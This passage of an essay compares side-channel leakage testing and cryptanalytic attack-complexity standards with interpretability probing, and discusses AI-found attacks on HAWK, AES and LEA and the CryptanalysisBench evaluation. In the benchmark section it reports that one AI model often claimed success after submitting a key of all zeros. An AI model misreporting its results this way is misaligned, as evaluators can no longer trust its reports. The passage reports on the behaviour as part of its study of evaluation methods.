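where s is a group's standard deviation and n its number of traces. If the data has no effect on the power, t should stay near zero. The device fails if t goes beyond 4.5, or below −4.5, at the same moment in two independent experiments. Chance alone produces a value that extreme only about once in 100,000 comparisons. The threshold has to be strict because a trace can contain thousands of moments, and each is another chance of a false alarm.

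Goodwill and colleagues tested three devices this way. An unprotected smart card reached a t of 74.9 and failed after four minutes of measurements. An unprotected programmable chip reached 190. A third device, which masked its secrets by combining them with random values, never exceeded 3.94 in three hours. But this device didn't allow repeated encryption of the same data, so the testers had to leave out the fixed-plaintext comparison, which had given the highest values on the other two.

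They also ran narrower tests, each of which sorts the traces by a single internal bit. On the unprotected programmable chip, t never exceeded 4.23 for any of the 128 S-box output bits in the round they examined. A tester who had checked only those bits would have passed a chip that failed the broader test by a factor of more than 40.

### What passing and failing mean

A device may fail the test even though the leak is useless to an attacker. For example, the power a chip uses to load the plaintext will differ between fixed and varying plaintexts, but this reveals nothing about the key. Goodwill and colleagues count only the middle third of the encryption in the fixed-plaintext test, which should exclude most differences of this kind. A device may also fail because of a real dependence on the key that is too small to matter, since a tester with enough traces can detect almost any difference.

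A pass is also hard to interpret. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.04 standard deviations. With 10,000 traces in each group, t should be around 2.8 and the device passes, but with 40,000 in each, t should be around 5.7 and the same device fails. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, attacked three ordinary AES devices and found that differences of about 0.04 standard deviations were enough to reveal key bytes. They calculate that a single test needs about 32,500 traces to detect such a difference reliably. The 2016 international standard for these tests required only 10,000 at the lower of its two security levels.

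The 2016 standard also failed devices too easily, because it replaced the strict threshold with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. Whitnall and Oswald show that a device with no leaks would then fail more than half the time once its traces had 600 points, even with the repeated experiment. They recommend that testers publish their error rates and the smallest difference their test could have detected. They also warn against measuring a device's resistance to attack by the number of traces a test needs, since an attacker who knows what to look for may need far fewer.

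More traces would not solve every problem, because the t-test compares only averages. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, describes a realistic masked design that looks very safe under the test but is easy to break. Standaert therefore separates the question of whether the measurements depend on the data from the question of where the exploitable leakage is. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), acknowledges that attackers with more resources can still break devices that have passed, and rates the assurance its methods can provide as low to medium.

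### Leaks that no single measurement shows

A masked chip never handles a secret byte x directly. It draws a random byte m and processes m and x ⊕ m at different times. Each value is random on its own, so no single moment in the trace reveals anything about x. But anyone who can read both values can recover x by combining them. Gammell and colleagues call this second-order leakage.

They also describe the opposite problem, in which many moments reveal the same thing. Erasing any one of them makes almost no difference to an attack, so methods that erase one moment at a time make all of them look harmless. These two cases correspond to the AND and OR gates that can mislead researchers who patch one component at a time. Gammell and colleagues don't mention patching, but their solution could in principle work on activations as well. They train one model to read the secret from the trace and another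 to prevent this by adding noise to the trace. The total noise is limited, so the second model learns to add most of it at the moments that leak most.

Even people with full knowledge of a device can overlook leaks. When researchers released ASCAD, a widely used collection of traces from a masked AES device, they attributed the leakage to two pairs of internal values. According to Gammell and colleagues, another group later found more values that contributed to it.

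A linear probe can fail on a neural network for the same reason that a t-test can fail on a masked chip. Suppose that two units hold the bits m and x ⊕ m. The usual linear probe gives each unit a weight and adds up the results. Neither unit is correlated with x, so the probe can do no better than predict 50% every time. A more flexible probe would find x, but only because the probe itself computes the exclusive-or. That doesn't matter to an attacker, but it is a serious problem for an interpretability researcher, because the network may never do that computation.

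### Encoded but not used

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check how much of a result is due to the probe. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the score measures how well the probe can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang subtract this score from the one on the real task and call the difference selectivity. A probe that gets 97% of parts of speech right and 93% of random labels has a selectivity of only 4 percentage points.

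They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that popular types of probe were not selective. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were considerably more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. Comparing the trained network with random ones, as the dead salmon paper did, is a separate check.

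A probe can pass both checks and still find something that the network never uses. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues has a unit that copies the input but doesn't affect the output, and a probe could read the input from it perfectly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) shows that something similar happens in trained models. The models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data constructed so that properties such as tense didn't help. Probes could still read those properties from the models' activations with accuracy well above chance. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors rather than from training on the task.

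To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change something inside it. Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then checked whether BERT had become worse at predicting missing words. Because any deletion does some damage, they also deleted random directions for comparison. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions worsened without it.

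Amnesic probing also has limits. A direction may carry other information as well, so the damage from deleting it might have nothing to do with the property. If the network stores a property in a form like m and x ⊕ m, linear deletion leaves it in place. Activation patching is now the more common test of whether a network uses a property, and Karayalçin and colleagues used it in 2025 to confirm what a network trained for side-channel attacks was extracting from its traces.

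In side-channel analysis, people seldom need to ask whether the device uses a value. Under the AES specification, for example, the S-box output goes into the next step of the round, so the chip certainly uses it, but an outsider may not be able to read it. A researcher using a probe can show that a value is readable but doesn't know whether the network uses it. The warning that detected leakage may not be exploitable therefore only partly resembles the warning that a network may not use what a probe can read. In both cases, a statistical association is weaker than the conclusion people want to draw from it. But whether a leak is exploitable depends on the attacker's skill and resources, while a network's use of a property depends only on the network.

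### One formula under two names

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much an investigator has learned. A probe that is right 90% of the time has learned nothing if 90% of the labels are the same and it always predicts that one. Researchers in both fields have therefore turned to measures in bits. Cassiers, in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, gives the formula for perceived information:

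PI(Y; L) = H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y | L)]

Y is the secret value, L is the trace, and q(Y | L) is the probability the attacker's model assigns to the true value. E is the average over many traces. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees the trace. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 8 bits for a random byte.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures how much a network's activations Z reveal about a label Y:

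I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − cross-entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(Y | Z), where q is now the probability the probe gives to the right label. Subtracting it from the entropy of the labels gives the formula for perceived information, with activations in place of traces. People normally train both probes and profiled attacks by minimising cross-entropy, so they are already trying to maximise perceived information.

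Suppose a probe predicts a bit that is equally often 0 and 1. It always reports 55% confidence, and it is right 55% of the time. It has then learned

1 + 0.55·log₂ 0.55 + 0.45·log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bit

If the same probe reported 90% confidence but was still right only 55% of the time, the result would be

1 + 0.55·log₂ 0.9 + 0.45·log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.58 bit

The activations contain as much information as before, but the probe's overconfidence lowers its score. Both formulas give a lower bound on the mutual information, the information an ideal model could learn, which is never negative. The gap between the bound and the mutual information measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *ML-PWS* (2025), which uses a similar bound for experimental time series, explains that a negative value only means the bound is loose. A probe score of zero or less therefore doesn't prove that the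 information is missing.

An attacker can find 0.007 bit enough, because the key stays the same from one trace to the next and many weak guesses can be combined. If 400 guesses are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Someone who wants to know what a network represents about one sentence can't combine guesses this way, because running the network again on the same sentence gives the same activations. Averaging over many sentences can show that the information exists, but it doesn't make the reading of any one sentence more reliable.

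The two fields also have different reasons for using a lower bound. A side-channel evaluator wants to know how much the best possible attacker could learn, so any gap between the bound and that amount is a defect. Evaluators often also calculate an upper bound, called hypothetical information. CESCA Lab's *Side-channel analysis* plots both bounds for one set of traces and places the mutual information between the curves. *Leakage certification made simple* argues that such measures give only loose bounds for the ideal attacker and are slow to estimate, and proposes estimating the mutual information itself.

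Measuring the full mutual information would not help much with probes. A network computes its activations from the text, so no layer can contain more information about the text than the input does. But a network can make information easier to read, which is what a deliberately simple probe measures. The information the probe misses is therefore part of the finding, and a score in bits means little unless the researcher also states what kind of probe produced it.

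### Finding a key without understanding the program

The closest precedent in cryptanalysis for probing is probably differential computation analysis, an attack on white-box implementations, which are programs that hide a cipher's key in encoded look-up tables. For years, attackers first had to work out which tables performed which steps and how the designer had encoded them. In 2016 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen showed that their new method often made this work unnecessary.

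Bos and Michiels explain that differential computation analysis treats a program like a chip card. The attacker runs the program inside a tool normally used to find memory errors and records what the program reads and writes. This record replaces the power trace, but contains exact bits without noise. The attacker guesses a key byte, predicts one bit of the S-box output for each plaintext, and sorts the records into two groups by the predicted bit. If the guess is right, the groups should differ clearly somewhere in the record.

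For a simple AES program from a 2009 hacking contest, the right guess produced the largest possible difference. At some positions, the recorded bit matched the predicted bit in every run, or was its opposite in every run. Sixteen records were enough to find the whole key. A more elaborate DES program, published as a challenge in 2007, had withstood specialists' attacks for five years. The new method needed 65 records, and the whole attack took less than an hour, including downloading the program.

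In the second program and others that the attack broke, the encodings should have kept the S-box output from appearing in memory. The attack worked before anyone could fully explain why. In one case, when the right key byte didn't rank first among the 256 candidates, it often ranked last. The attackers noticed that this pattern could also reveal the key, although they had no theory that predicted it.

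Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues (2018) later explained the attack's success in *On the Ineffectiveness of Internal Encodings*, proving that the usual encodings are too weak to stop it. A related analysis covers the linear part of the encoding, which replaces each bit of the S-box output with the exclusive-or of several bits. If this were the only protection, the attack would succeed only when at least one output bit was left unmixed. Otherwise, the right key guess would produce no difference. Designers usually add a nonlinear step that scrambles the result in groups of four bits. This step helps the attacker because it brings back differences that take only a few specific values for the right key.

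These attackers don't compare their work with interpretability, but they too faced a computation they could see and didn't understand. They searched the recorded values for one they could predict, which worked because they knew the cipher. A 2013 challenge scrambled its inputs and outputs in an unknown way outside the program, so nobody could calculate what the internal values should be. The statistical method failed there, and the attackers had to reverse-engineer the program. Probes also depend on prior knowledge, because they can find only properties that someone has thought of and labelled.

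The attackers could extract a key without explaining why the attack worked, because a correct key decrypts messages however they found it. A probe can also be useful, for instance to flag suspicious outputs, even if nobody knows how the network represents the property. But the later analysis of the encodings let researchers predict which ones would defeat the attack. Without a comparable explanation for a probe, researchers may not learn where it fails until they try it on new texts.

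## Attack complexity as a standard for interpretability claims

A correct key proves that an attack works, but many published attacks would take far longer than the age of the universe to produce one. Cryptanalysts can still judge these attacks because the inventors state the resources each attack would need, and anyone can compare those with the resources needed to guess the key. Interpretability researchers rarely state anything similar for their claims.

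### What an attack has to state

Cryptographers call the stated cost the attack's complexity. It usually includes:

- how many plaintexts and ciphertexts the attacker needs (the data), and whether the attacker must be able to choose them
- how long the attack takes, often counted in encryptions so that the figure doesn't depend on the computer
- how much memory it uses
- how likely it is to succeed
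- how many rounds it covers, if the target is a reduced-round cipher

An attack also has to beat the generic attack, which works on any cipher with the same key length because it doesn't depend on the cipher's design. For AES with 128-bit keys (AES-128), the generic attack tries up to 2¹²⁸ keys and needs almost no memory and only one or two known plaintexts.

The chance of success matters because an attacker can always stop guessing early. Someone who tries 2⁸⁹ keys has about one chance in 550 billion (2³⁹) of finding the right one. An attack that takes just as long but succeeds 63% of the time is far better, even though nobody could carry out either.

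### An attack that runs

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the secret key undoes the disguise.

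In 2025 van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of HAWK's lattice could find the key much faster, but this left open how to find one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show how to compute such a symmetry from public information. The hard part of the attack is now to find shortest vectors in a lattice with n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for HAWK-512. The cost still grows exponentially with n, but from a much lower starting point:

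| Version | Expected cost before | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The exponents fall by 41%, 28% and 37%. The block size, a setting of the lattice computation that largely determines how much computation the attack needs, roughly halves. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they use different units, and a reader who knew only that key strength was cut in half would expect the attack complexity for HAWK-512 to fall to 2⁷⁵.

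HAWK-256 is a small version for testing attacks, and the new attack recovers one of its keys in a few hours on a single server. Checking this takes little expertise, because a recovered key either produces valid signatures or doesn't. Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers, having confirmed the result, withdrew HAWK from the competition a day after publication. They did not wait for anyone to recover a HAWK-512 key. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

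### An attack that exists only on paper

The other attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, presents it as an improvement on a 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean. In the older attack, the attacker guesses parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, uses each guess to undo those rounds, and looks up the result in a huge table describing the four rounds in between.

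The attacker had to try all 256 values of one of the guessed bytes. Because the AES S-box takes the inverse of a byte in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a fixed affine step, the unknown byte changes the results in a regular way. The model found a fingerprint of those results that stays the same whatever the byte is, so one look-up can now replace 256.

The saving is smaller than a factor of 256 if the fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old look-up did. Nasr and Carlini count every operation in S-box look-ups and treat 160 of them as one encryption, since AES-128 substitutes 16 bytes in each of 10 rounds:

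old attack: 2⁹⁶ guesses × 1,280 look-ups / 160 = 2⁹⁹ encryptions

new attack: 2⁸⁸ guesses × 1,690 look-ups / 160 ≈ 2⁹¹·⁴ encryptions

Further optimisations reduce the 1,690 look-ups to 388 and the total to 2⁸⁹·³. This is where Anthropic's claim of a 200- to 800-fold speed-up comes from. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main steps of both attacks on the same machine. The measurements imply a speed-up of about 360 over the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 over a version of it that uses their own optimisations. The new attack improves on the older one in every unit they tried, but the size of the improvement depends on the unit and on how well the older attack is tuned.

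Data is a bigger obstacle than time. Both attacks need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, all encrypted with the same key. Streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the new attack is no better than the old one if attacks are judged by the largest of their data, time and memory. They also describe a variant that uses less data and more memory. Its largest requirement is 2⁹⁶·³, compared with 2⁹⁹ for the best earlier version.

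The 63% chance of success follows from the amount of data. The attack works only if the plaintexts include a rare kind of pair, and 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts contain one such pair on average, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

### Checking what nobody can run

Nasr and Carlini tested the attack in pieces:

- They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.
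- They ran it on full-size seven-round AES with two shortcuts. They used the key to pick out the rare pair, and they built only the table entry that should match. This recovered 50 keys out of 50.
- They tried all 2³² guesses for four bytes of one key to see whether wrong guesses would match the right table entry by accident. Only the correct guess matched.
- They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that random data will almost never match the full fingerprint.

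Each of these checks leaves something out. The miniature attack shows that the parts work together but not that they save any work, since its table has about 2³⁶ entries and trying every key would take only 2²⁴ steps. The Lean proof covers the full fingerprint, but the attack stores only the first 13 bytes. The proof also assumes that wrong guesses produce uniformly random data. Nasr and Carlini therefore base their estimate of false matches on the experiments rather than the proof.

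The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic is more confident about a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, although it has published much less about that attack. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ operations. The new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, so anyone with the program could pick a random key and see whether the attack finds it.

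| | HAWK-256 | AES-128, 7 rounds | LEA, 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone run the full attack? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main evidence | A recovered key | Tests of the parts, a miniature cipher, partial proofs | Recovered keys |
| What remains uncertain | The exact cost for larger versions | Whether the parts cost and do what the analysis predicts at full scale | The exact amount of data, and which keys are harder |

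### Auditing claims about growth

It is easier to check how much work an attack takes at one problem size than to check a claim about how that work grows. Cryptographers call an attack polynomial if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. If it grows as n³, doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any such power, so larger keys usually can't save a scheme from a polynomial attack.

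A month before Anthropic's attack, four other researchers had proposed an attack on HAWK that they believed ran in polynomial time. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how an attempt to implement it with the help of AI models showed that it does not. The attack repeats a randomised procedure until it succeeds. Each run is fast, so the total running time depends on the number of runs needed, and the estimate of that number relied on unproved assumptions.

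Saarinen tested the proposed attack on tiny versions of HAWK. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts with n = 8 and in none of 51 with n = 16. The second sample is too small to prove much by itself, but a quantity closely related to the number of attempts rose from 242 to 87,330, about 360-fold, when n doubled. The attack was supposed to need about n³ of its most demanding calculations, so doubling n should have increased their number about 8-fold. One of the proposers later accepted that an assumption was wrong.

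In 2025, Carlini and others published a label-only attack on neural networks, which they described as polynomial in the number of neurons and layers. Ito and colleagues found that this claim depends on an assumption about how often neurons switch on and off. The attack needs inputs at which a neuron switches, and these are very hard to find for a neuron that is almost always on.

If a neuron is on for a fraction p of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a neuron that is on half the time, but about two in a million for one that is off for one input in a million. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on pictures of digits and clothes, and found that the rate at which the attack found a neuron's switching points was roughly proportional to this probability, and that the probability for the most one-sided neurons fell exponentially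 from layer to layer. If it halved with each layer, the attacker would need about half a million times as many queries for such a neuron in the twentieth layer as in the first.

The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing. But a neuron that is always on still affects the next layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that can ruin the rest of the attack. Ito and colleagues conclude that label-only extraction is not always polynomial. They also propose working out the missing neuron's effect from switching points in the next layer. The copy may then have different weights from the original, but it gives the same outputs as long as that neuron stays on. The attack's complexity therefore depends partly on whether the attacker must recover the original weights or only match the outputs.

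Carlini's group later added a complete demonstration without white-box access. Its target was an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, whose biases the group had adjusted so that every neuron was on for about half the inputs. Ito and colleagues point out that this network is unusually easy to attack. Their later attack on trained networks needed about 2³²·³ queries with four hidden layers and 2³⁶·⁶ with six, a 20-fold increase. But they also chose to collect 20 times as many switching points for the deeper networks, and none of these small networks had a neuron that was always on. The results show that the attack can work on trained networks, but not how the number of queries grows with depth. The faster sorting method of Chen and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it reduces computing time but not the number of queries.

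### Carrying the standard over

None of these cryptanalysts proposes applying their standard to explanations of neural networks. An argument for doing so would need three premises:

1. Researchers can state the cost of an explanation in a common unit.
2. Some method that requires no understanding of the network can serve as a baseline, as guessing keys does for ciphers.
3. Researchers can state in advance what counts as success.

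If all three hold, we can compare explanations of different networks, and we can reject an explanation that does no better than the baseline.

### A unit of cost

Voita and Titov proposed measuring probes in bits in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In their setup, two people have a network's activations for the same set of sentences, but only one knows the labels, such as whether each sentence is in the past tense. The measure is the number of bits that person has to send for the other to know all the labels. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a first batch of labels in full. Both people train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then train it again on all the labels sent so far.

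The total is small only if the probe becomes accurate after seeing few examples, so it measures effort as well as accuracy. In the first layer of ELMo, probes could predict both real parts of speech and random labels with more than 90% accuracy, but the random labels took several times as many bits.

A cryptanalyst would recognise a weakness in the unit. Suppose the labels are yes or no, a probe on layer A needs 100 of them before it can compress the rest to 0.2 bits each, and a probe on layer B needs 500 but then predicts the rest perfectly.

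| Labels to send | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits | 500 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 + 9,900 × 0.2 = 2,080 bits | 500 bits |

Layer A can look better than layer B when probes are trained on 1,000 labeled examples but worse when they are trained on 10,000, even though the network is the same. Whitney, Song and colleagues raised this problem in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors* (2020). One alternative they propose is to set an acceptable error and report how many examples a probe needs to reach it. Cryptanalysts report attacks in a very similar way, giving the amount of data used together with the success rate.

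So the first premise holds for probes if researchers agree on the type of probe, as cryptanalysts agree to count 160 look-ups as one encryption. It is harder to defend for circuits. We could count a circuit's heads or connections, but a single head can do something simple or very complicated.

### A baseline to beat

An obvious generic attack on a small network is to run it on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, uses this attack as the baseline for explanations. Its main example is a small transformer that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, and outputs the largest. Running the transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works.

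An explanation of how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. For example, if the network finds the largest number by attending more strongly to larger ones, researchers can measure how much more strongly it does so, then use this to bound its error and prove a minimum accuracy without running every combination of numbers. They can judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the proven minimum is to the true accuracy, just as cryptanalysts weigh an attack's running time against its chance of success.

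Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the small errors have the same sign. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 could then add up to 1, but random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.1.

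This standard has already separated better explanations from worse ones. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on one group, with less computation than running every input.

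For a language model, the baseline of trying every input can be calculated but not run. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, so it has roughly 2¹⁵⁶ possible inputs of just ten pieces. That alone doesn't rule out the comparison with cryptanalysis, since nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ AES keys either. But researchers seldom need a guarantee that covers every input. If they only want to know a model's average accuracy to within about one percentage point, they can test it on 10,000 random examples, and an explanation is unlikely to take less computation than that. The second premise therefore holds for claims about all inputs, or about rare ones that a random sample would miss, but claims about average behaviour have to be compared with sampling, which is very hard to beat.

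### A criterion for success

How hard it is to find a circuit depends on what we require of it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined many versions of the problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They prove that finding the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce a network's output on one input is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Many related problems are also hard, and some are hard even to approximate well.

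It is much easier to find a set of neurons that reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron whose removal would change it. We remove neurons in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where the output changes, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing, so it explains much less than the smallest circuit would.

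Exhaustive search for the smallest circuit is infeasible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, more than the number of AES-128 keys. Finding circuits in trained networks may still be feasible in practice, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and typical cases may be easy. For the same reason, cryptographers don't accept NP-hardness as evidence that a cipher is secure. Still, someone who claims to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour should state which of these problems they have solved. A researcher who used a fast heuristic has probably not shown that the circuit is the smallest.

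This premise is the easiest of the three to satisfy, because researchers can always choose a criterion and publish it. But they can also choose one that is easy to meet. In cryptanalysis, the goal comes mostly from what users need the cipher to do, whereas an explanation of a network can serve many purposes.

### The number of hypotheses tried

Attack complexity does not include the cost of discovering the attack. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on computation for each of its two main results. Early in the AES project, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find and had to be told several times to keep looking for something new. By the end it had produced about a billion tokens (pieces of text). Along with the paper, Anthropic (2026) released a log of the run in which the model found the main idea, including ideas that it proposed and then rejected.

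Failed attempts don't weaken an attack that recovers keys, because anyone can check the key. But they matter a great deal when the evidence is a statistical test, as in the dead salmon experiment. If a researcher runs independent tests of 20 false hypotheses and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The AES attack falls between these cases. No lucky guess could have recovered 50 keys out of 50, but a long search may select for mistakes that are hard to notice, especially in the parts of the attack that nobody can run. Interpretability researchers are often in a weaker position, because they may choose among many components, prompts and measures before they settle on a circuit. They could easily report how many they tried, and readers could then weigh the evidence accordingly. However, the count doesn't measure how good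 the explanation is, because a correct explanation can come from either a lucky first guess or a long search.

### Reduced rounds and toy networks

Cryptanalysts who can't break a full cipher can still measure their progress. For seven-round AES-128, the time for attacks of the kind Nasr and Carlini use fell from 2¹¹⁶ in 2010 to 2⁹⁹ in 2013 and about 2⁹⁰ in 2026. The target was the same each time, with three fewer rounds than the full cipher. Anthropic's other results fit on similar scales, with 13 of 24 rounds for LEA and 6 of 32 for Serpent.

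The scale doesn't predict when the full cipher will be broken. Each extra round can vastly increase the resources an attack needs, and an idea that works once may not work again. Nasr and Carlini show that their fingerprint can remove one guessed byte but not a second, because the other bytes get mixed together first.

Interpretability researchers also begin with simplified targets, such as transformers that add numbers or find the largest of four. These are more like the miniature AES with a 24-bit key than like seven-round AES. A reduced-round cipher keeps every component at full size and only repeats them fewer times. A toy network usually differs from a language model in its width, number of layers, training data and task all at once, so nobody can tell how far apart the two are. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a complete account of a network that adds numbers is a bigger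 step than a partial account of how GPT-2 picks a name.

Researchers can still use miniatures to measure how the required work grows with size if they keep everything else fixed, as Saarinen did with HAWK. Interpretability researchers could do something similar with Pythia, whose models come in several sizes and were trained on the same texts. They would choose one behaviour and one success criterion, then report how much work an adequate explanation takes at each size. But a larger model may perform the task by a different method, whereas an eighth round of AES does the same thing as the seventh. Comparing models by size would therefore be less reliable than comparing ciphers by number of rounds, though still better than comparing unrelated toy networks.

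## Key recovery and tests with a hidden answer

A sceptic can check a recovered key without following the cryptanalyst's reasoning. The sceptic picks a new key, hands over only what the attack needs, and compares the answer with the key. A random guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so one success practically rules out luck. The HAWK-256 keys were easy to check for this reason. Could interpretability researchers test their methods the same way, with an answer that only someone else knows?

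### A game with a fresh secret

Cryptographers describe such tests as security games, which fix what the attacker may ask and what counts as winning. The distinguishing game is one example. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, turned games like this into software to measure how well AI models can break 191 ciphers, signature schemes and similar designs. A program called the challenger holds all the secrets. The AI model works in a separate, sealed-off environment, where it can read the scheme's source code but can send the challenger only the queries that the game allows. Each test has four steps:

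1. The model studies the code and chooses a game, such as finding the key or forging a message.
2. It writes an attack script that runs without further help.
3. The software runs the script in new sessions, and the challenger draws new secrets for each.
4. The script submits an answer, which the challenger compares with the rules for winning.

New secrets matter because a script that had simply stored the right answer from an earlier session would now fail. Some games only ask a yes-or-no question, so a guess wins half the time. For these, the script has to win at least 17 of 20 sessions. The chance of doing so by tossing a coin is

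(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to win exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 sessions.

A model's own report of success doesn't count. Claude Haiku 4.5 often reported success after submitting something like a key of all zeros. It broke none of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, while Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, broke 42.

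A win proves that the script can get the secret out of this particular program but doesn't explain why, so Fluri and colleagues had to read the models' logs to find out. In a second group of 142 schemes, nearly all without a known practical attack, the models broke 14 at full strength. Only two of these had a flaw in the design, while two had incomplete specifications and ten had bugs in the code the designers submitted. One of the design flaws was in SpoC, an encryption scheme that skips a scrambling step when there is nothing to encrypt. Two queries then reveal enough of the internal state for an attacker to work backwards to the key. Two models found this attack independently.

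The models might also have remembered an attack instead of working it out, since a remembered attack can also recover a new secret. Fluri and colleagues therefore looked closely at AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models recovered the secret with simpler methods that needed more data, but none reproduced the new attack's main idea.

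### Networks that break masked chips

The interpretability work closest to key recovery comes from side-channel analysis. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025, the latest version of *It's Not Just a Phase*) studies small neural networks that break masked AES devices. These devices split the S-box output s into two shares, a random mask m and s ⊕ m. The networks learned to predict s, or its Hamming weight, from whole traces without being given the masks, so they must have learned to combine information about the two shares.

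Karayalçin and colleagues wanted to know how the networks did this, and they didn't use the masks in their analysis either. Evaluators often can't get the masks of a real product, even when the manufacturer cooperates. The study used three public collections of traces. The table below shows rises in perceived information, which measures how many bits a model extracts from a trace. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

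| Collection | Measurements | Training traces | Sudden rises | What the network could then tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES_CTF | Power, 32-bit chip | 30,000 | Epochs 15–40 and 70–85 | High and low Hamming weights, then also even and odd ones |
| ESHARD | Electromagnetic, 32-bit chip | 90,000 | Epoch 4 | High and low Hamming weights |
| ASCAD | Electromagnetic, 8-bit chip | 200,000 | Epochs 8–12, with a small further gain until epoch 25 | The two lowest bits of the S-box input, then also of the output |

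Each rise suggested that the network had just learned something specific, so Karayalçin and colleagues compared the activations shortly after each one. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and plotted every trace by its position along two of these directions.

In the CHES_CTF plot after the first rise, traces with a low Hamming weight for s lay along one diagonal and traces with a high one lay along the other. After the second rise, the plot looked more like a chessboard, with even and odd weights alternating about nine times in each direction. A byte has nine possible Hamming weights, from 0 to 8.

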